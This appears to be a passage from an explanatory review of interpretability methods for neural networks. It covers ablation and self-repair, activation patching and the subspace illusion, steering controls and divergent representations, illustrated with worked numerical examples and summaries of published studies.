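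A more recent experiment tested the second possibility. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a language model with 125 million weights in which some units compute an explicit logical combination, such as "A and not B", so that a researcher can see what each combines. One unit in the first layer separates punctuation and common words like "the" from content words like "Nintendo". Removing its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. (A nat is a unit of training error. An increase of 1 nat means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, about 37 per cent of the probability it gave before; for 0.001 nats the figure is 99.9 per cent.)

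Oskin then removed the direction for this distinction from the layer's whole output, and so from every unit that contributes to it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. Removing a direction that marks sentence boundaries did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one, and the damage was 4.2 times as large at the relevant positions as elsewhere.

The contrast arises because many units contribute to the same direction. If 200 units each add 0.01 along a direction, removing one of them lowers the total from 2 to 1.99, while removing the direction lowers it to 0. Oskin concludes that researchers who remove single units will systematically underestimate what a redundant network uses. The ratios don't show how large the effects are, though. If removing a random direction has almost no effect, an effect 148 times as large may still be small. The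 finding also concerns the direction, so it gives the labelled unit only an indirect role, as a sign that a feature the model uses is active.

### Later layers that make up the loss

Redundancy of this kind exists before any removal. Later layers can also mask the effect of a removal by changing what they contribute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

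Researchers measured each attention layer's importance by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers resample the layer's output and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also deprive later layers of input they need.

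The later layers were compensating. After one attention layer was removed, another further on would contribute more, which is why the effect is named after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads. Some late layers of neurons also normally lower the preferred word's score, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was gone. These effects were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Removing a layer that directly contributed 10 points would therefore lower the score by only about 3. McGrath and his co-authors warn against treating a component as unimportant because removing it has little effect.

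Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δscore − Δdirect effect

When an attention head is removed, the rest of the network can make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the remaining 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in the later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcorrected and predicted better without the head. The paper concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely.

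It is unclear why a network would develop this ability, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. One suggested explanation was dropout, a training method that encourages spare capacity by switching off random parts of a network, but Chinchilla was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that components occasionally break by accident during training, which would have a similar effect.

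Ahmad and colleagues propose that there is often no reaction to explain. They had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the verdict: giving them their values from the opposite statement removed 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers then varied the dose in these core neurons and measured the contribution *E* of other directions in the network. Within the natural range, from −1 to +1, it lay close to a straight line:

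*E*(λ) = *own* + *γ*λ

Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope *γ* clearly different from zero, and in 52 of these the slope was negative. A direction with a negative slope opposes the core neurons in the intact model, and opposes them less as their signal weakens. The researchers fitted lines to the results at three doses, and these lines predicted the results at two other doses to within about 9 per cent of the range. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

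This account may be easier to reconcile with dormant backups than it seems. A direction with *own* = 0.5 and *γ* = −0.5 contributes nothing at a dose of +1, so it looks inactive in the intact model. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.5. A researcher who compares only those two states would think it had switched on to replace the missing neuron, although it followed the same rule throughout. Of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small's name task, seven fitted the line, all of them counterweights, and three did not. The main experiments covered only one kind of judgement and used directions chosen for their link to words about truth. There is therefore good evidence that compensation is a standing opposition in that task, but much weaker evidence that this explains self-repair in general.

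### Two causes, each enough

Mueller traces false negatives to the theory of causation on which ablation is based. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 version, an event E causally depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Ablation tests the second condition, which neither Suzy's throw nor Billy's would meet. Lewis accepted that a cause can fail this test, and he extended the definition to chains in which each event depends on the one before.

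Removing a feature may leave the output unchanged even if the feature strongly affects another feature that the output depends on. Mueller takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

One remedy is to measure something closer to the feature. Mueller examined how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. An earlier analysis had found a feature in the fourth layer that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into it, because that analysis kept only features whose removal changed the final answer. Mueller instead used the fourth-layer feature's activation as the measure *m* and found its sources: features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers,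 then for increasing sequences. The drawback is a much longer list of parts, some incidental, such as a feature that responded to numbers in citations.

McGrath and colleagues suggest using the theory of actual causality, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern has developed for such puzzles. Roughly, the investigator may hold some other things at their actual values and then test whether the effect depends on the suspected cause. Gong and colleagues ran a test of this form on the name task. They removed GPT-2 small's three main heads and froze the backup heads they had identified at their outputs from the intact model. With the backups unable to respond, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply.

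Freezing works for a backup because its actual contribution was small, but it fails when two parts both act at full strength. In the five-unit network, holding B at its actual value of 1 while removing A still leaves max(A, B) at 1, so the researcher has to remove both together.

### Damage that misleads

Removing a feature can also make it look more important than it is, or suggest the wrong role for it. This can happen when two parts cancel each other out, as D and E did in the five-unit network. Together they contribute nothing, but removing only one leaves the other's effect unopposed, which can do damage. That damage is real, but it does not mean that the removed part produces the answer. Removing both at once reveals the cancellation.

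The damage from removing a feature can also be misleading because the altered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training. Language models rescale each activation list to a standard size before turning it into word scores, and Rushing and Nanda found that this step alone can distort a result. For example, the list (3, 4) has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the correct word's score is the first number divided by the length, the score is 0.6. If a head contributed (0.5, 3) to this list, its direct effect on the score is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, so it helps. Zeroing the head leaves (2.5, 1), with a length of about 2.7, and the score rises to 0.93. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the head had been suppressing the correct word.

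Rushing and Nanda observed such reversals in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M. They estimate that rescaling may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. In another head of that model, on the tokens where it helped most, zero ablation shrank the list every time, mean ablation 99 per cent of the time and resampling 91 per cent. Resampling is gentler, then, but no replacement value avoids the problem entirely. (In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation to rescaling, so its share evidently varies.)

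Finally, removing almost anything large enough does harm. When Oskin removed the logical units from all twelve layers of the finished model, the error rose by 5.16 nats, well above the single-layer total of about 3.5. But removing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the error by 4.63 nats, so most of the damage would have followed from removing any group of that size. The 5.16-nat rise alone is therefore not strong evidence that the model relies on explicit logic. Early in training the gap was much wider, with a rise of 3.20 nats for the logical units and 1.11 for the random ones.

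### What makes a good control feature

Removing a control feature shows how much damage to expect from removal itself. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such controls in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, a study of spatial reasoning. They trained SAEs on the activations of language models answering multiple-choice questions. In one task the model had to work out which way somebody faces after a series of turns, and in another it had to find the final position after a series of moves, rotations and reflections. Removing the top spatial features cut accuracy by 29 per cent on the first task and by 14.5 per cent on the second, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect.

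The second result is more convincing. The study's Qwen model, in the version trained to follow instructions, got between 52 and 62 per cent of the position questions right, depending on the language, so it had an ability to lose. On the direction questions it scored 26 to 28 per cent, where guessing among four options would give 25. With 200 questions, the standard error at chance is about 3 points. A relative fall of 29 per cent from a score of 28 per cent leaves it at 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Probes could also barely read the direction from the activations. It is hard to see how removing knowledge of directions could do this to a model that had shown almost none. The removal may have disturbed how the model chooses among the letters A to D.

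An and colleagues removed the features with the highest estimated effect on the output, but they do not report choosing control features with equally high estimates or equally strong activations. If the controls were mostly weak or inactive features, removing them would do little whether or not they were spatial. A fairer comparison would pair each spatial feature with a non-spatial one that is about as active and influential, and would also test both removals on questions unrelated to space.

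Gong and colleagues matched their controls much more closely, to test whether the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the three main heads or to any comparable damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in network depth and in how much their removal harmed task performance and shifted the model's output. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time when the main heads were removed, but only 40 per cent of the time, slightly below chance, when these sets were removed instead. The size of the disturbance cannot explain that difference.

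### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even a well-controlled average may not describe any of the inputs it covers. Suppose a researcher tests a feature on the name task. Half the prompts begin "Mary and John went to the shop" and half begin "John and Mary went to the shop". In every prompt, John then gives somebody a drink, and the researcher measures the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

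| Prompts | Number | Preference, intact | Preference, feature removed | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary named first | 500 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| John named first | 500 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| All | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average effect is zero, although the feature affects the output on every prompt, because it helps when Mary is named first and hurts by the same amount when John is. If 800 of the 1,000 prompts had named Mary first, the average would have been 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and the researcher would have reported a helpful feature.

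*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a milder real case from this task. An SAE feature appeared important over the whole set of prompts, but its activations showed that it took part only when the sentence named the giver first. The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its mean. In the table above, a standard deviation of 2 around a mean of 0 should make a reader suspicious. However, the variance cannot identify the groups, and a researcher who tries many ways of splitting the data will eventually find one that, by chance, seems to matter.

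The same issue arises when researchers remove single neurons from image classifiers, so *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the loss of accuracy both overall and for each class of image. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a removal that lowers accuracy on one class from 80 to 30 per cent without affecting the others lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found widely different effects within one small network. Removing one neuron lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, another neuron mattered almost exclusively for a single class, and removing a third had a positive effect.

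### Certified interventional fidelity

Researchers usually report an average effect as a single number, often after watching it change during the experiment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee. Before testing, the researcher specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions (which parts to change and what to replace them with) and a score between 0 and 1. The method then gives an interval for the average score over those two distributions.

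If the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* beforehand, a standard interval extends on either side of the measured average by

√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

where δ is the accepted chance of error. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, that is 0.03. The formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because a run of luck will sooner or later carry the average past any fixed target. Asiaee's intervals hold at every moment of the experiment at once. The simplest version pays for this with a margin of 0.07 after 2,000 tests. A second version takes account of how much the scores actually vary, and its margin in tests on GPT-2 small's name task was about 0.005. It needed 357 tests to certify that a set of 13 heads recovers at least 95 per cent of the model's normal behaviour, a claim that the simpler version could not certify with 2,000.

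Stating which interventions were used matters as much as stating the interval. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then tested whether the simplified and original networks still agreed after some of those units took their values from another image. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time. At a 50 per cent chance, agreement fell to 69 per cent, so an agreement figure can't be interpreted without the swap rate.

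A certified mean effect can hide opposite effects on different kinds of prompt. Suppose the researcher with the name feature knows that effects can range only from −2 to +2, and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 prompts, the researcher can use the fixed-size interval to certify that the mean effect is between −0.17 and +0.17, which is true but misleading. If the researcher had declared the two kinds of prompt as separate targets and split δ between them, the same data would have been enough to certify an effect of at least +1.7 on one kind and at most −1.7 on the other. To scan all 144 heads this way, the researcher would have to divide δ by 144, or by 288 for two kinds of prompt.

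The choice of score can also hide opposite effects. For the GPT-2 tests, Asiaee scores how much of the normal behaviour returns after restoring a set of heads, and sets negative scores to 0. If restoring the heads brings back all of the behaviour on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half, the unclipped scores are +1 and −1, with a mean of 0. Clipping changes them to 1 and 0, so the certified mean is close to 0.5. Rescaling the scores instead, as in the name example, keeps the negative ones.

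## What replacing or adding a feature can show

Ablation tests whether a trained model can do without a feature. A researcher can also give the feature a value from another input, or add to it, and see whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. Redundancy and self-repair are less likely to hide the feature's effect here, because the researcher adds a signal instead of removing one. But the change may affect the output through a route the model does not normally use.

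### Patching a city name

Suppose a language model completes "Paris is a city in" with "France" and "Rome is a city in" with "Italy". A researcher who wants to know where the model holds the information that decides the country can use activation patching:

1. Run the model on the Paris prompt and save *a*ₚ, the activation list of the token "Paris" at a middle layer.
2. Run the model on the Rome prompt and record the margin *m*, which is the score of "France" minus the score of "Italy".
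3. Run the Rome prompt again, but replace *a*ᵣ, the list for "Rome" at the same layer, with *a*ₚ. Let the later layers continue from there and record the new margin.

The effect of the patch is

*m*(Rome prompt | do(*a* = *a*ₚ)) − *m*(Rome prompt)

If the margin rises from −6 in the second step to +5 in the third, the effect is 11 and the model now answers "France". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with a similar case, in which an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower makes a model place the Colosseum in Paris.

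How much a successful patch shows depends on its location. Patching at the start of the network is equivalent to typing "Paris" instead of "Rome", so it will work in any model that can name the two countries. Patching at the last token of the last layer copies the finished answer. Success between these two points is more informative, but it still doesn't show what information the patch moved. The activations copied from "Paris" may contain the country, or only the identity of the city, from which later layers work out the country.

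To be more specific, the researcher can patch a single direction *v* of length 1 and leave the rest of the list alone:

*a*ᵣ ← *a*ᵣ + (*v* · *a*ₚ − *v* · *a*ᵣ) *v*

If the activation along *v* is 7 for Paris and 1 for Rome, replacing Rome's value with Paris's adds 6*v* to Rome's list of activations. If the model then puts Rome in France but still names the Tiber as its river, *v* is a better candidate for a country feature than a direction that changes both answers.

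Steering needs no second prompt. The researcher adds a fixed amount of a direction, whatever its current value:

*a* ← *a* + α*Mv*

Here *M* is the feature's highest activation in some collection of text and α is the chosen strength. If *M* is 8 and α is 2, steering takes the activation for Rome from 1 to 17, more than twice the highest value in the collection. Patching would take it to 7, a value that does occur.

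### Enough to change the answer

If either method makes the model answer "France", the change was enough to produce that answer on that prompt, at that layer and at that size. Philosophers and statisticians call this sufficiency.

Replacing or adding a feature can change a model's output even if the model doesn't need that feature. In the five-unit network, forcing unit A to 1 on the input *x* = 0 flips the output, yet the network still copies its input perfectly without A. The city model might likewise have two directions, either of which is enough to produce "France".

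If adding a feature changes which country a model names, that does not show that the model normally uses the feature to name countries. A strong enough push along almost any direction that affects word scores will change the answer, even if activations never vary along that direction in ordinary use.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov and his co-authors showed that this can happen even when the patch uses only natural values from another prompt. For example, suppose a layer produces two numbers, (1, 0) for Paris and (−1, 0) for Rome. Later layers don't use the first number. A positive second number would make "France" more likely, but the second number is 0 for every city. The model gets the country by a route that uses neither number.

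The researcher now patches from Paris into Rome along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The activation along *v* is 1/√2 for Paris and −1/√2 for Rome, so the patch adds √2*v*, which is (1, 1). The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

| What the researcher patches | Result for Rome | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First number** | (1, 0) | None, since later layers ignore it |
| **Second number** | (−1, 0) | None, since it is 0 for both cities |
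| **Both numbers** | (1, 0) | None |
| **The diagonal** | (0, 1) | Moves towards "France" |

The first number differs between the cities but cannot affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. They call the second direction dormant because it could affect the output but normally does not vary. The diagonal combines the two, so patching along it turns a difference in the first number into a change in the second. The patched activation is at right angles to both of the originals.

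Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between Mary and John. The model needs information about which name came first, and earlier work had found that certain attention heads supply it. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as much as possible. They trained one direction in the neurons of the ninth layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream, the activations to which every layer adds its output.

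The ninth layer has 3,072 neurons, but they affect the rest of the network only through the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are therefore disconnected, which makes many misleading combinations possible.

| What they patched | Average fall in the preference for the right name (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Neurons: trained direction** | 46.7 | 4.2 |
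| **Neurons: same direction without its disconnected part** | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| **Neurons: whole layer** | −8 | 0.0 |
| **Residual stream: trained direction** | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| **Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part** | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| **Residual stream: whole list** | 123.6 | 54.8 |

A fall of 100 per cent would mean that the model no longer preferred either name. Patching the neuron direction removed nearly half of the preference, but patching all the neurons, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened it. The residual-stream direction passed both comparisons. No direction in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so the researchers treated directions as disconnected if three important later heads did not respond to them. The residual-stream direction was also close to the direction those heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78,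 compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

When the researchers replaced the neuron layer's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction in the layer that changed the model's answers, and its effect was even stronger. The patch therefore did not depend on anything training had put in those weights.

The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores a fact. Editing methods can make GPT-2 XL, a larger model, say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by slightly changing one layer's output weights. Earlier researchers had noticed that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact is apparently not stored. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 these edits closely resemble an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. An edit can therefore succeed by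 activating a dormant pathway, which is enough to change the model's answer but doesn't show where the fact is stored.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, got nearly the same numbers for GPT-2 small. The neuron direction changed 4 per cent of answers, and the residual-stream direction changed about 70 per cent. They dispute the interpretation, arguing that such directions reflect how a network represents information and should not be called an "illusion".

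Wu and colleagues mainly argue that removing the disconnected part can make a working direction fail. They use a small network from the original paper, which turns an input *x* into three numbers (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the input to the output, so patching it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output because twice −0.4 plus 0.8 is zero. When Wu and colleagues patch with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

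This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescaled remainders to length 1, and doing so here brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading direction in this network, an equal mix of the first two numbers, also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction. The test cannot identify the misleading direction here, with or without rescaling, because with a single output number every remainder points the same way. GPT-2's layer has 768 output numbers, so the test is more informative there, but it is weak evidence on its own.

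Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2 per cent too low to count as finding anything, since they have changed about 85 per cent of answers in other work. They note that a preference can halve without changing behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example is far from typical of this task, where GPT-2 small prefers the right name by 3.5 points on average, or odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing that preference by 46.7 per cent would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several parts of the model normally contribute to the answer, and that three components with this much effect would together change it. The neuron direction had a real effect, but usually not enough to change the answer alone.

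The objection is stronger for facts, because Makelov and colleagues trained each of those directions on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on that pair may only insert the answer "Rome", and it would probably fail on other landmarks.

Both sides can agree that patching the neuron direction changes the output. Their dispute bears on the further claim that the ninth layer's neurons normally carry the order of the names. The results from the whole-layer patch and the random weights are both evidence against that claim, and neither depends on the test that Wu and colleagues criticise. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that cancel, as D and E do in the five-unit network, but they think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the conference version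 of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Harmless and harmful divergence

A dormant direction does not vary on natural inputs, so activating it produces a combination of values that would not otherwise occur. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, study such divergence from natural activations more generally. Even a simple swap can cause it. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. In real language models, they found divergence with all three methods they measured: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction,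 and patching trained directions.

Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. When the next layer multiplies its input *a* by weights *W*, adding a vector *d* with *Wd* = 0 doesn't change the result, because *W*(*a* + *d*) = *Wa*. Similarly, if later layers depend only on whether a number is positive or negative, changing it from 2 to 5 makes no difference to them, even if 5 never occurs naturally alongside the other values. The change would still matter for a claim that the intervention reproduced a natural activation.

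Harmful divergence can activate hidden pathways, which are parts of a network that are inactive on all relevant natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units whose activations sum to a score. The network assigns an input to class A if the score is positive and to class B if it is zero. They steered two B inputs towards A by adding the average A input minus the average B input.

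| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, steered | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Second B input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the output for both B inputs to A, but the first output changes only because unit 3 fires, which it never does on a natural input. Steering would look completely successful to a researcher who checked only the outputs.

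Moving the steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A inputs removes the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that divergence caused it. The confirmation is weaker than it looks, because that point is the average of the two A inputs, and the network gives the average a score of 0 as well. The activity of unit 3 is better evidence.

A hidden pathway can also cause problems only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, whose score rises with a number supplied by the context. The steered first input stays in class A while that number is below 0.75 and becomes C above it. Without steering, no input in the example becomes C while the number is below 1.25. If the researcher had tested only numbers up to 0.7, the intervention would have seemed to work perfectly.

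Their proposed remedy is to train the patched direction so that the result resembles natural activations. For the city model, the researcher would average the activations of natural prompts that have the properties the patched prompt is supposed to have. Calling that average *c* and the patched activation *â*, the penalty is

½‖*â* − *c*‖² − ½ cos(*â*, *c*)

Training minimises this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, together with the error in the model's answers. The penalty would discourage the diagonal patch in the two-number example. If the natural average for France is (1, 0), the patched activation (0, 1) has a penalty of 1, compared with −0.5 for (1, 0).

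In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate of the patches. In an artificial task with ten classes, training only on a version of the penalty cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while success stayed above 99 per cent. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. However, the artificial tasks were very simple, and the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues say that less divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

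### Features that look separate

Steering that changes the intended property may also change others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using artificial English sentences in which they controlled the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By the usual correlational measures, most features responded to only one of the four properties, though each property was spread over many features.

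They then chose the feature with the greatest estimated effect on each value of a property, such as positive sentiment or science, and set it to five times its maximum in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured what changed. For each feature they calculated

selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |changes in values of other properties|

where each change is in the logarithm of the probability. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve conditions they report, so the unintended changes together were three or four times as large as the intended one. Since the sum covers several values, each unintended change was usually smaller than the intended one. With eight other values, for example, a selectivity of 0.25 means that each changed half as much as the target on average. Some individual features were much more selective, with scores above 1.

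Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Effects can add up like this even when the features are not independent. Suppose a sentiment feature raises the score for science by 1 and a science feature raises it by 3. Together they raise it by 4, even though the sentiment feature affects the science score. Mueller and colleagues conclude that features can act on separate parts of the activation space and still influence each other's properties downstream.

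Five times the maximum is a very strong intervention, so some of this interference may come from divergence and be weaker at natural values. The measurements also come from probes rather than text the models wrote. But the experiment shows that a feature's correlation with a single property is a poor guide to what steering it will do.

### Steering personas in both directions

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used steering in *Many Are My Names* to study how Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model, represents the speaker. They compared the model's activations when it answered as the default assistant, played a character such as a janitor or a dog, or wrote a story. They steered each candidate SAE feature at +2 and −2 times its peak activation, generating 72 passages per feature. A language model described the effects, and two people checked a sample of its judgements.

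The researchers chose steering because ablation often gave false negatives. This can happen when an SAE splits one property over several features, or when the model recovers the same information from other tokens. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed behaviour the researchers had already linked to it.

Increasing and decreasing feature 133 in the ninth layer revealed effects that a change in only one direction would have missed. Increasing it made passages more literary and the characters more vivid. Decreasing it made the prose plain and also made the model sound like an assistant trying to write a story or play a part. The feature was active in all the story samples and in at least 97 per cent of samples for three of the four characters, but in only 4.3 per cent of the assistant samples. These results suggest that the feature helps move the model between speaking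 as a character and speaking as the assistant.

Danilov and colleagues abandoned ablation because, when removing a feature changed nothing, they could not tell whether the feature was redundant or unused. Steering a feature strongly in either direction does not settle this either. The researchers therefore warn against treating feature 133 and its companion as necessary or sufficient for speaking as a character, or as the only features involved.

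A feature passed their consistency test if it produced its described effect in at least 10 of 12 passages in two or more groups. As a control, they applied the same test to 50 random directions at each of three layers, matched in size to the real features. At the earliest layer, 72 per cent of the random directions passed, and at the other two, 60 and 40 per cent did. A consistent visible effect is therefore very weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the model.

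The kind of effect a direction has is better evidence. At the earliest layer, a quarter of the real features made text more literary, but none of the 36 random directions that passed did. Across all layers, none of the 86 random directions that passed brought out the assistant. Real features rarely did either, and at the same rates only three or four of the 86 would have, so finding none is suggestive but not conclusive.

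### Five ways to disturb a chess model

Different replacement values can also support opposite conclusions about the same feature. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a latent reasoning model trained to play chess, which has four thoughts (activations fed back into the model) before each move. Kshirsagar disturbed these thoughts in five ways, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, and counted how often the model produced a legal move in 100 positions.

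| What filled the thought positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning (%) | Legal moves after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average thought for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random noise of matching size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Filler tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Exact zeros | 1 | 9 |

A researcher who tried only zeros would conclude that the model depends almost completely on its thoughts, while one who tried only noise would conclude that it ignores them. The comparison favours the second conclusion about the thoughts' content, because substituting an average thought, which contains nothing about the particular board, did no detectable harm. Zeros probably did so much damage because they never appeared in the model's training. When Kshirsagar repeated the tests after reinforcement learning on 1,000 positions, removing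 the thoughts did small but statistically significant harm, while substituting the average thought or noise still did no detectable harm.

The model's thoughts may have contained little of value. It found the best move in only 9 or 10 per cent of positions, which Kshirsagar estimates is about the rate for random legal moves. A stronger player might depend more on its thoughts. Even so, the table is a good reason not to trust any single type of intervention.

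### Controls for a steering claim

Suppose a researcher claims that the direction *v* is a country feature because adding it makes the model place Italian cities in France. Without steering, the model's activations for French and Italian cities differ by 6 along *v*. The researcher adds *v* at three strengths, repeats each test with random directions of equal size, and asks the model unrelated questions while steering along *v*.

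| Amount added | "France" with *v* (%) | "France" with random directions (%) | Unrelated questions answered correctly with *v* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 97 |
| 6 | 85 | 1 | 96 |
| 16 | 100 | 5 | 60 |

The row for strength 6 is good evidence for the claim, because the effect is large at a natural strength, random directions do not reproduce it, and the model keeps its other abilities. If the researcher had tried only strength 16, the damage to unrelated answers would have made the result much harder to interpret. A steady increase with strength is also more convincing than a sudden change at an extreme value, which may mean that steering has activated a hidden pathway.

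Other real features of the same size are a harder control to beat than random directions, which may point where the model's activations hardly vary. Danilov and colleagues used 40 randomly chosen SAE features as controls in a second experiment, which measured how far steering moved the model's activations from the assistant towards a character. They steered at much lower strengths, a quarter and half of a typical peak, and allowed for the movement a feature would cause just by already pointing along that line. The features whose suppression had brought out the assistant still moved the activations in the expected direction.

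The unrelated questions should include some that are close to the claim. A model that now answers that Rome is in France may also answer that Romans speak French, which a country feature could explain. If it also answers that the Colosseum is in Paris, the direction may be closer to "Paris" than to "France". Mueller and colleagues found the interference because they measured properties such as tense and subject area as well as the one they steered. Testing only the steered property would have missed it.

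Finally, the researcher should test *v* on cities and sentences that weren't used to find it. Wu and colleagues insist on this for trained directions, and Makelov and colleagues found that training on only a few names can produce a direction that works for little else. But new inputs cannot expose every misleading direction. The one in GPT-2's ninth layer still had its effect on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, and only patching the whole layer showed that something was wrong.

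## Whether the evidence from one model fixes a single explanation

Ablation, patching and steering each rule out some explanations of what a trained model does. The evidence identifies a single explanation if it rules out all the others. Otherwise, it establishes only what the remaining explanations have in common. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can work out that their average is 5 but not what either number is.

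The five-unit network that copies its input is small enough to check every possible circuit by hand. Each unit can be kept or set to zero, which gives 32 circuits, and 20 of them still copy the input perfectly. Three of those 20 consist of a single unit, either A, B or D. Someone who found only D would be right that it is enough by itself, but wrong to call it the only mechanism.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

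Researchers usually want to know which steps a network goes through as well as which parts it uses. Causal abstraction is a test for this. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition roughly as

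τ(Run(*L* with change *i*)) = Run(*H* with change ω(*i*))

where *L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to one into changes to the other.

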